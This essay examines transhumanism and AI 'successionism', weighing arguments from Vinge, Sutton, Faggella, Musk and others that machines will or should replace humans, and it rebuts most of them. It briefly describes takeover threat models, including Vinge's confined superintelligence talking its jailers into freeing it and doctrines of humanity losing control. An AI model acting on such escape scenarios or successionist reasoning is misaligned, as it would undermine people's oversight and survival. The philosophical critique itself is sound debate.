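# Transhumanism and the replacement of humans by machines: does advanced AI make human obsolescence inevitable?

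## What "obsolete" and "inevitable" mean in this debate

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. It developed in the twentieth century alongside the idea that machines will one day think better than people do, and several writers worked on both. Some transhumanists, AI researchers and technology executives now hold that nobody can prevent such machines from being built, and that humans will then become obsolete, meaning that they will lose their place as workers, as decision-makers or as a species. The inevitability thesis is the claim that all this will happen whatever people choose to do.

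Some people welcome human obsolescence and some are resigned to it. Others hope to escape it by joining their minds to machines, and many reject the claim that advanced AI makes it inevitable. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "obsolete", which can refer to work, power or survival, and "inevitable", which can mean anything from certain to likely.

### Transhumanism and its aims

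The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, put the word "transhumanism" into print in 1957. In his short essay *Transhumanism*, he argued that the human species can transcend itself "if it wishes", with "man remaining man". He compared humanity to someone who wakes up as managing director of evolution and cannot refuse the job. Huxley thought people inescapably steer evolution on Earth, whether they mean to or not, but he left the direction up to them. The means he proposed were education, a better social environment, population policy and techniques of spiritual development, and he did not mention thinking machines.

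The organised movement came later and owed less to Huxley than the shared name suggests. The philosopher Max More introduced "transhumanism" as the name for a worked-out philosophy in 1990, and by his account Huxley's earlier use of the word came to light only years later. More called his version extropianism, after "extropy", his metaphor for a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists seven principles: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. In it, More described humanity as "a transitory stage" in the development of intelligence and looked forward to a posthuman condition. A posthuman is a being that is descended from humans or made by them, and that has capacities far outside the human range.

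Practical optimism is the principle most relevant to inevitability. Max More contrasted it with faith, which he thought makes people passive by presenting progress as a gift from an outside force. He believed a better future will come only if people create it.

Also in 1998, an international group wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). They hoped to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth, and asked for wide personal choice over enhancement. Humanity+, the movement's main organisation, adopted the present eight-point version in 2009. The declaration describes "possible scenarios", some of them wonderful and some in which people lose most or all of what they value, and calls for careful deliberation about which to pursue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the drafters, gave his own older one-sentence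 definition of transhumanism in an April 1998 mailing-list message, *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998). It says that people "can and should" use technology to overcome their biological limitations, but not that they will.

More (2013) wrote in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that transhumanists believe progress is possible and desirable, but that no specific prediction is essential to their philosophy. He conceded that some of them are drawn to graphs of accelerating technology, but maintained that none believes in genuine inevitability. That claim is too generous, as an essay by Vernor Vinge will show below. Bostrom (2005) was more careful in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, reporting that some transhumanists thought a sudden transformation through AI was likely, while others thought it would probably never happen.

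Transhumanism is mainly a programme for what people may do to themselves, whereas replacement by machines would happen to them. A view about moral standing connects the two. According to More, transhumanists typically base moral status on a being's sentience and personhood, whatever its species or material, and the Transhumanist Declaration likewise extends moral concern to future artificial intellects. Anyone who accepts this has no objection in principle to a future whose most valuable minds are not human, but concluding that humans ought to make way for those minds takes much more argument.

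### From Butler's letter to the singularity

The prediction that machines will take over is older than transhumanism. Samuel Butler made it in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the pen name "Cellarius". In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler argued that machines evolve much as animals do, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection, and that people were building their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. He thought machine supremacy was "simply a question of time". He called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

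Butler's letter is mock-solemn (he muses on courtship between steam engines), but two of its arguments have lasted. One is that machines will overtake people if they keep improving at the same rate. The other is that people's failure to stop is evidence that they never could have.

The British scientist J. D. Bernal shifted attention from machines to the human body. According to Bostrom, Bernal speculated in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) about space colonies, bionic implants and mental improvement through social science and psychology. The hope that people might keep pace with machines by merging with them, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made famous, comes partly from this book.

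In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that most later arguments rely on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He considered it only "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and nobody did.

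Three modern terms grew out of Good's passage:

- **Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every mental task. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can carry out any cognitive task that a human can.
- **Recursive self-improvement** is the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, explain why the loop might run fast. As long as people do the research, their abilities limit its pace. Once AI systems do most of it, that limit disappears. Computing power and energy remain as bottlenecks, and AI might loosen even those by designing better chips.
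- **Alignment** means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims and respect the limits that its makers or users intend. It is the problem behind Good's proviso about docility.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium in March 1993 (Vinge, 1993). He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the world would fail beyond it. His four possible routes to it were computers that "wake up", large computer networks, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

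Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such an intelligence under control. He compared a physically confined machine to a human prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to give the jailers that happened to set him free. Vinge also thought competition would work against building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted, more dangerous rival. If he was right about competition, solving alignment would not be enough, since people would still have to choose the safer machine over the stronger one.

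For Vinge the prospect was alarming. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have treated machine successors as something to welcome.

### Losing work, losing power, dying out

Obsolescence is the loss of a role because something else fills it better. In this debate the role may be economic (work), political (decisions) or biological (existence), and humans can lose any one of these without losing the other two.

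Economic obsolescence on its own is a familiar forecast. Amadori and colleagues use the name "replacement doctrine" for a family of views that expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning civilisation. Its boldest adherents foresee near-complete automation, with people staying in the economy only as owners of capital and consumers. These people would have no work that anyone would pay for, but they could still vote, own property and live long lives.

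Butler's letter describes humans losing political power but not their work. Machines rule over people as people rule over horses and dogs, and people probably live more comfortably than in their "present wild state". Everyone still has work because the machines need humans to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.

A biological loss without the others is harder to picture, since a species that machines had wiped out would obviously hold no jobs or offices either. But humans could also disappear by changing. More imagines people who apply technology to themselves until "human" no longer describes them accurately. If everyone took that path, the human species would come to an end, and yet nobody need have lost a job or a vote to a machine. The same persons, or their descendants, would still hold both. (Whether a person really survives so deep a change is a dispute of its own.)

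Evidence for one loss is therefore not automatically evidence for another. A forecast that wages will collapse, for example, is not a forecast about who will govern. One loss may well contribute to another. Governments might care less about citizens whose labour and taxes they don't need, and Vinge reports a remark by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that governments might decide they no longer need citizens. But the claim that one loss would lead to another needs its own evidence.

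### Three readings of "inevitable"

The word "inevitable" stands for at least three different claims about any of these losses:

- **Unconditional:** it happens whatever anyone does.
- **Default:** it happens unless people coordinate to stop it.
- **Probable:** it is likely, all things considered.

Resistance is pointless only if humans will become obsolete whatever anyone does. The claim that obsolescence will happen by default is closer to a call for resistance, since it identifies what would have to change to prevent it. The claim that obsolescence is probable leaves open how much anyone's choices matter.

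Some invented figures show how far apart the readings are. Suppose obsolescence has a 95 per cent chance if governments and companies fail to coordinate and a 10 per cent chance if they succeed, and suppose success itself has only a 10 per cent chance. The overall probability is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865.

A forecaster could honestly put the probability of obsolescence at about 87 per cent even if people's choices could greatly reduce it. Suppose the risk is 95 per cent without coordination and 10 per cent with it. The forecast is then high mostly because the forecaster gives coordination only about a 1 in 10 chance. If the public took the forecast to mean that obsolescence was inevitable and stopped trying, so that the chance of coordination fell to 2 per cent, the forecast would have helped raise the probability of obsolescence to about 93 per cent.

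Vinge's essay uses all three readings within a few pages. He begins with the steady improvement in computer hardware, which leads him to say he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He treats this as a claim about probability, allowing that the brain may outperform the computers of his day by as much as ten orders of magnitude, in which case the Singularity might never come.

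Vinge then argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a good reason to think that a ban in one country would fail, and it supports the default reading. But Vinge also says that progress would continue even if all the world's governments were in deadly fear of the outcome, and he gives no separate reason for this. His argument depends on a rival outside the ban, and a ban that covered everyone and came with effective inspection would leave no rival.

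By the end of the passage, Vinge calls the Singularity "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. He could reply that people are too competitive ever to coordinate universally, in which case the default and unconditional readings would be equivalent in practice. But that is an empirical claim about people. We have to test it by looking at what societies have done when they had reason to refuse a technology, and we can't just assume technological determinism, the doctrine that technology follows its own course and society adapts.

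People still reason this way. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane collect the usual explanations for why companies go on developing AGI. One is "Gabor's Law", the maxim that whatever is technically possible ends up being done. Another is that companies and countries are in a race, so if Microsoft or Alphabet stopped, OpenAI or Meta would continue, and if the United States slowed down, China would not. In each of these examples, one party stops alone. They also cite the open letter of March 2023 that called for a moratorium and gathered more than 33,000 signatures while the industry carried on. This is evidence against appeals without enforcement, but it doesn't help decide between the unconditional reading and the default one, because both predict that such an appeal would fail.

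El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite a survey of 2,778 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That is alarming, but a one-in-ten chance does not make an outcome probable, let alone inevitable. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane conclude that such figures do not establish an inevitable path, because politics and regulation also shape it.

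### The argument in four premises

People who argue about AI often leave part of their reasoning unsaid. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and supporting premises, and had two human coders check a sample of thirty speakers. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76 per cent relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Forecasts were nearly always explicit. About a third of claims about causes were not, and speakers left value judgements implicit even more often. One podcast is a narrow sample, though the finding is a good reason to write the case for obsolescence out in full:

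1. AI that exceeds people at practically every mental task is possible.
2. Someone will build it.
3. It will outcompete people for the roles they now hold.
4. Whoever loses such a competition loses the role.

The conclusion that people will lose their roles is inevitable in the unconditional sense only if each premise holds whatever people choose. If the premises are only likely, the conclusion is less likely than any of them. For example, if each of four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has a chance of about 41 per cent.

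The inference from being outperformed to losing a role is also much stronger for some roles than for others. It is plausible for jobs, because an employer who can buy better work for less money will usually do so. A judge or member of parliament holds office by law and does not lose it merely because someone else is wiser. People do not need to outperform anyone to exist, so the inference applies to them as a species only if machines compete with them for land, energy and other necessities, and nobody restrains the machines.

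The main positions part from the argument at different points. The entries below are approximate, since people within each camp differ.

| Position | AI beyond human ability is possible | Someone will build it | It will outcompete people | Losers of the competition lose the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successionists, who think AI should take humanity's place | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept, and welcome the result |
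| Supporters of merging human minds with machines | Accept | Accept | Accept only for people who stay as they are | Accept |
| Handoverists, who would deliberately give aligned AI lasting authority for human benefit | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept for political decisions, deny for survival |
| Defenders of human primacy, who want humanity to remain the main directing force in world affairs | Mostly accept | Treat it as a choice | Accept for many tasks | Deny: people can reserve roles for themselves |
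| Sceptics about obsolescence | Divided | Divided | Deny, at least for some work | Divided |

People in the same camp can disagree about alignment. Amadori and colleagues contrast the replacement doctrine with two others, dominance and extinction, whose adherents expect superintelligence soon. Adherents of the dominance doctrine assume that the operators of a superintelligence will keep control of it, so whoever builds it first will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Most people would then lose their say to the machines' owners. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control, because the techniques for keeping it are not on course to be ready in time. The machines would then displace everyone, including their builders. Amadori and colleagues add that the doctrines are not sharply separated and that many experts hedge between them.

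People who agreed on all four premises would still have something to argue about. Koçak and colleagues compared the investor Ray Dalio with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and found that both expected AI to eliminate jobs. The two differed over whether a few people would get most of the gains and whether displaced workers would recover without help from policy. Evidence might settle those questions, but the two also differed over whether the transition was worth the loss of stability, and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for government action.

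## The view that machines will and should succeed us

Successionists usually predict that machines will end up running the world, and add that this would be good even if humans then died out. Either claim could be right without the other, so each needs its own argument.

### Moravec's "mind children"

The best-known image of this view, machines as humanity's offspring, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected these offspring to take over from humanity in a "postbiological" world. He argued that people pass on language, skills and knowledge as well as genes, and that this cultural inheritance has grown enormously while the genes have barely changed. Culture has so far needed human brains and hands, but Moravec thought machines would soon maintain and extend it by themselves. Most of what people hand down would then no longer depend on human bodies.

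In this view, machines are humanity's heirs in a fairly literal sense. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), quotes Moravec as saying that he is less alarmed than many because he sees future machines as "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec asks people to feel about machines as parents do about their children. Most parents hope their children will outdo them, and don't regard being outlived by them as a defeat.

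He also wrote about copying human minds into computers, and Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, groups him with Ray Kurzweil as a prophet of technology that frees the mind from the body. But the argument about offspring does not depend on copying, and it gives people now alive a parent's consolation rather than a way to survive.

Even if machines are like humanity's children, parents who welcome a brilliant new child do not normally disinherit the others. Kulveit points out that most people want their own children to inherit the future, and machines that took humanity's place would take that future from those children too.

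### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton has put the forecast into a tighter form. He won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four reasons:

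1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Patel agreed with all four. Sutton sets no date for his forecast, and it does not depend on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, which he thinks are a dead end.

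Sutton's argument that the outcome is inevitable depends on humanity's disunity, since a united humanity could decide to stop. He is right that humanity is not united. But refusing one technology requires much less agreement than deciding how to run the world, and governments that agree on little else have signed treaties against particular weapons. Like Vinge's argument from competition, Sutton's supports only the default reading of "inevitable" unless such an agreement on AI is impossible.

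The claim that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, given unlimited time, is harder to dispute. Human brains are physical objects, and the writer David Shapiro, a former successionist who now argues against the view, notes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that no law of physics makes the human form the peak of intelligence. There is also no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. Patel mentioned AlphaGo, a program that played Go better than any person, and its successor AlphaZero, which beat AlphaGo. Still, "will not stop" is partly a prediction about what people will choose, so this step is no more certain than the claim that nobody can stop researchers.

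Sutton's claim about power is the weakest of the four. The best evidence for it is that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, largely because humans are more intelligent. Among humans, intelligence and power are much less closely linked. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not get to decide where it was dropped, and few countries are run by their most intelligent citizens. Sutton could reply that the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and people will be larger than the gap between a physicist and a president. He could also reply that his claim is about what happens "over time", so even a small advantage could be decisive, because one lapse in human control would be enough.

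That is a serious reply, but it assumes that the machines will want power for themselves, or at least want things that bring them into competition with people. An aligned superintelligence could gather vast resources while its owners held the power. Sutton's fourth step therefore depends on the unstated premise that alignment will fail or that people will not bother with it. Shapiro adds that investors have no reason to fund a replacement for humanity, though he admits that people might delegate one decision after another until machines were in charge, without anyone planning it.

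Sutton concludes that AI or augmented humans will succeed us, so even if all four steps of his argument hold, they don't show that machines will replace humans. A world run by enhanced people would fit his conclusion, and it would also satisfy many transhumanists who would be horrified to see humanity die out.

### From "will" to "should"

After giving his four steps, Sutton encouraged people to feel positive about succession, but none of the steps supports this. Gaining resources and power doesn't show that the winner deserved to win, as with an army that wins a war. The claim about power may seem to support his view because it is easy to slide from "more intelligent" to "better". If succession really were unavoidable, that would be a reason to stop resisting it but not a reason to celebrate.

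Sutton bases his case for welcoming machine successors on other claims, which he made later in the conversation with Patel. He argued that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building a mind would be a triumph of science and the humanities. He also argued that plants, animals and people make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work, but the makers of designed minds would understand them and could alter them at will. Such minds could, in his view, go on to design others. He considers this change as important in the history of the universe as the formation of stars, planets and life.

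However, an event can matter on a cosmic scale without being good. The pride Sutton recommends also depends on the builders understanding what they have built, and Patel worried that machines would gain power quickly while people still did not fully understand them.

Sutton also suggested that people may regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as alien and be horrified, and that this "feels to me like a choice". If so, kinship doesn't give people who choose to see AIs as alien a reason to welcome being succeeded by them. Patel objected more bluntly that the Nazis were human, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis merely because they were our descendants.

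Sutton then argued that humanity's record is poor enough that people should be open to change. Patel replied that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what sort of revolution was on offer. Patel's reply seems right to me, whatever one thinks of the record. A bad present is a reason to look for improvements, but it is very weak evidence that this particular change is one.

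The argument about entitlement is better. Sutton thinks that humans should not assume that being here first entitles them to the future, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future must go the way one wants. This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to fix the course of history for the next million years. But anyone who builds a superintelligence that takes over the world also imposes a future on everyone else. Sutton partly accepts this, since he told Patel that change should be voluntary. However, it is hard to see how this change could be voluntary if, as the first step of his argument says, humanity is too divided to refuse it.

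Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, infers "should" from "will" more openly. Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, holds that the laws of thermodynamics favour futures in which matter has organised itself to capture more energy, and that people should therefore help the process along. But the fact that something tends to happen, as iron tends to rust, doesn't mean we should help it happen. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence. Max More had warned transhumanists against that kind of faith.

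### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a standard that a successor would have to meet, which Sutton's argument does not. He calls an AI that meets it a "worthy successor", meaning one so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel heard him make the case at a symposium and described it in Vox. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He asks why people should stand in AI's way if it could carry the flame much further, and could have experiences of bliss and create kinds of moral value that people cannot imagine.

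For Faggella, the successor must be conscious and able to spread and enrich conscious life beyond what humans could manage. He also talks about "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life, and about a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

Much of this view is attractive. Most people who have thought about it agree that suffering matters whatever kind of body the sufferer has, and transhumanists have long said the same of artificial minds. Few of us wish that evolution had stopped at some earlier ape to keep it from being surpassed. And if consciousness could only either end with humanity or flourish among the stars in nonhuman minds, I suspect many people would choose the second.

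Those are not the only options, though. One torch can light another without going out. To get from "conscious machines would be valuable" to "humans should step aside", Faggella needs to show that there is no room for both, and that a more valuable being may displace a less valuable one against its will. Shapiro considers the second of these a plain non sequitur. He argues that replacement could be right only if humanity were inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and he asks by whose standard anyone could establish all that. (Whether a machine could have the inner life that Faggella's argument requires is a separate problem.)

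Faggella's conditions are also hard to reconcile with Sutton's forecast. Competition favours machines that are good at getting resources and power, and a machine could excel at both without being conscious. If such a machine displaced humanity, the flame would go out, so anyone who takes the conditions seriously has as much reason as any defender of humanity to fear a careless race to build superintelligence. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then writing as though they had shown that whatever succession happens by default will be good.

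Faggella has held at least two symposiums on the idea. About 100 people attended one in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), which summarised a report in Wired. Samuel attended another, an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. There the former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

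Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that he hoped AI would learn to merge with humans and then direct both its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company went further and said he would be content if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. This updates Moravec's argument about inheritance. But libraries also preserve human writing, and few people would take comfort in libraries surviving if nobody were left to read them.

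### "Speciesism" and the biological bootloader

Elon Musk says that in 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for objecting to the idea that digital minds should take over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, gives a similar account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Philosophers use "speciesism" to mean giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and the word is meant to recall racism.

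The charge of bigotry would be fair against someone who thought a conscious machine's suffering didn't matter, but wanting humanity to survive doesn't by itself make someone a bigot. People can believe that another nation's citizens matter as much as they do and still object to being conquered by that nation.

Musk's position has changed. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this looked increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the idea without expressing that hope. Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, 2026) starts from these two posts. She explains that a bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer is switched on and prepares it for the main program. After that the bootloader has nothing left to do, though the computer does not necessarily delete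 it.

Davis thinks people can probably do nothing to ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, because by definition it will act in ways they can neither conceive of nor counter. But a beginner playing chess against a strong computer can be quite sure that it is trying to win, even without being able to foresee its moves. Davis's conclusion doesn't follow from her definition, because the outcome depends on whether people can decide what a superintelligence tries to do, and the definition leaves that open.

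She also finds something like awe in Musk's 2025 post, and suggests that being a bootloader need not be bad. She writes that people do it for one another all the time, and gives the example of the immigrants who came through Ellis Island. This idea is humane, and it is probably the most appealing version of successionism for anyone who has already decided that the outcome is settled. But those immigrants chose to make the journey, and they made it for their own descendants.

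On 5 October 2026 Musk returned to the phrase, writing on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) collected some of the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Musk to be "ready to replace humans with machines", the psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his endgame, and Dean Ball of OpenAI described him as claiming that humanity was building its successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, that Musk had recast an old warning as a possible success while remaining concerned about AI safety.

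The post is compatible with both, since Musk did not say what happens to people once the bootloader has finished. *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), published in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist in July, reported that he thought people might lose control of AI completely within ten years, and that the relationship might come to resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees. He also thought extraordinary abundance for everyone was the most likely outcome. That sounds like a forecast of political obsolescence in which people survive and live well. But he added that nobody should press a stop button even if there were one, so he was judging what should happen as well as predicting what would.

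In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from an earlier interview that Musk would be satisfied as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent, whether or not humans survived. This is a critic's inference. Musk's remarks show fairly clearly that he accepts the loss of human control, but not that he wants humanity to die out.

### How common the view is

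Nobody seems to have good numbers on how many people hold this view. Samuel, Shapiro and Torres each give an impression, and none of them cites a survey. Samuel writes in Vox that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. She reports that the New York symposium drew staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, along with people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Shapiro describes the believers as a growing but still small chorus. Torres asserts that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a machine takeover.

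Attending the meeting is weak evidence that someone holds this view. Carson went to disagree, and some other attendees told Samuel they were transhumanists who wanted to keep some version of humanity going. An invitation-only meeting about worthy successors will also attract people who like the idea, so it can show that some employees of leading AI companies hold the view, but not what share of them do.

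Public support for e/acc is even harder to interpret. Samuel notes that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. A person might do any of these things out of enthusiasm for fast technological progress. Andreessen has also written that people will always be "the masters of technology", which is close to the opposite of successionism.

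The number of successionists also depends on the definition. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the label covers only those who want entirely separate machines to displace humanity, and leaves out the larger number in Silicon Valley who want to become posthuman themselves. Torres expects ordinary humans to die out either way, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want their resources. But many who want to become posthuman would reject that prediction, so it seems fairer to count as successionists only those who accept the replacement of humanity as a goal.

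### Why the idea might spread

Kulveit has tried to explain the appeal of successionism in a way that doesn't depend on whether it is true. He takes a memetic approach, treating ideas as competitors for space in people's minds and asking what helps some of them spread. An idea spreads more easily if it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash.

In his view, people who build AI feel many such tensions. Most of them know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, yet they work to make it more capable and think of themselves as good people. They may also grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side of history. And they grew up with the generally reliable rule that technological progress makes life better. Successionism relieves all these tensions. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, its builders can see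 themselves as heroes on the winning side of history and expect a good future.

Kulveit thinks such an ideology will mostly recombine ideas that are already popular: that humans are cruel and irrational, that prejudice against other kinds of mind is like racism, that AIs are our children, and that progress cannot be stopped. He expects the pressure to be greatest on people closest to AGI development, and to grow as AGI approaches. Chatbots may add to it, since some of them persuade people that they are conscious and deserve moral consideration. He acknowledges that successionism is a less common way to relieve the tension than telling oneself that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first.

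The obvious reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, and a person may believe something because it is comforting and still be right. One could tell a similar story about Kulveit's side, since people who believe that AI threatens everyone's life can see themselves as the few who understand the danger and might save the world. Kulveit accepts the general point and gives his reasons for thinking successionism false in a separate appendix.

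Kulveit's account affects how much weight to give to the believers' expertise. Suppose a survey found that successionism was unusually common among researchers at the leading AI companies. A successionist could argue that these researchers know the most about AI and so best understand where it is heading, while Kulveit could argue that they have the most to feel guilty about and that the belief eases their guilt. Because both explanations predict the same survey result, the number of experts who hold the view would be weak evidence about whether machines ought to replace people, a question that expertise in building AI doesn't cover anyway.

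## The view that people should merge with machines

Many transhumanists who expect machines to surpass people want to become humanity's successors themselves by merging with the machines. They propose two ways to do this. A brain implant would connect a living brain to a computer. Mind uploading would copy the workings of a brain into software, which could then run without a body.

### The case for joining the machines

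Ray Kurzweil proposed the best-known timetable for merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast machines with human-level intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil uses "the Singularity" to mean a merger of humans and machines, whereas Vinge used it to mean the point beyond which prediction fails. Kurzweil expects tiny robots to travel through the bloodstream to the brain in the 2030s and link its outer layer, the neocortex, to computers in the cloud. He thinks this will multiply human intelligence millions of times by 2045. His main evidence is the exponential fall in the cost of computing over many decades.

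The AI half of this timetable has held up well. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect superintelligence within five years. The half about merging has not, since cheaper computing doesn't by itself make brain surgery safer or explain how neurons store a memory. Even Kurzweil's dates leave several years in which machines match people but hardly anyone has a brain link to the cloud. Merging lets people escape obsolescence only if it arrives before machines have taken the roles that people wanted to keep.

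In *The Merge* (2017), OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, people may serve as a bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away. He thought the process "probably cannot be stopped", because science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. Yet he ended by calling for worldwide coordination, which would be pointless if it could not affect the outcome. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) criticises this way of writing, which describes going beyond the human as both a contest and fate.

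Altman's idea of a merge is also very broad. It could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and he thought it had begun already because phones and social media steer what people do and feel. Close friendship with a chatbot protects nobody from replacement, since an employer can replace a worker who has one as easily as a worker who doesn't. Electrodes don't clearly solve his problem either, because two parties stop fighting when their aims agree, and connecting a brain to an AI doesn't bring that about. If the AI had a harmful goal, the connection would give it a way into the brain.

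Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues that AI will make people obsolete unless they merge with it. Erler and Müller (2025) note in *AI as IA* that how people would do so is "much less clear". Musk's more specific argument concerns bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between a person and a machine. People speak and type slowly, while computers exchange billions of bits a second. Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that for a fast machine, communicating with a person would be like talking to a tree. The newsletter e184, in *BCI for an AI world*, likewise calls human communication rates "shockingly low". On this view, a faster connection would let people take part in what the machines are doing.

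Fear of lost power led Vie McCoy, a researcher at Altman's company, OpenAI, to announce a resignation on 4 December 2026 to work full-time on what McCoy calls "Coevolution". *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) quotes McCoy as suspecting that "we are on track for permanent human disempowerment". McCoy fears political obsolescence more than biological obsolescence, and summarised this as "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)". AI researchers use "p(doom)" for the probability of a catastrophe such as extinction, and the zoo is a future in which machines look after people who no longer govern themselves.

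Altman used "co-evolution" in 2017 to describe a process already under way, in which AIs change people and people then improve the AIs. McCoy treats co-evolution as a cause to work for. Using the word doesn't commit anyone to implants or uploads, because two species can evolve together and remain separate, as bees and flowers have.

### What implants and uploads can do in 2026

Neuralink's device sits in the skull, with fine threads of electrodes running into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons when the person tries to move a hand, and software turns the pattern into commands for a cursor or a robotic arm.

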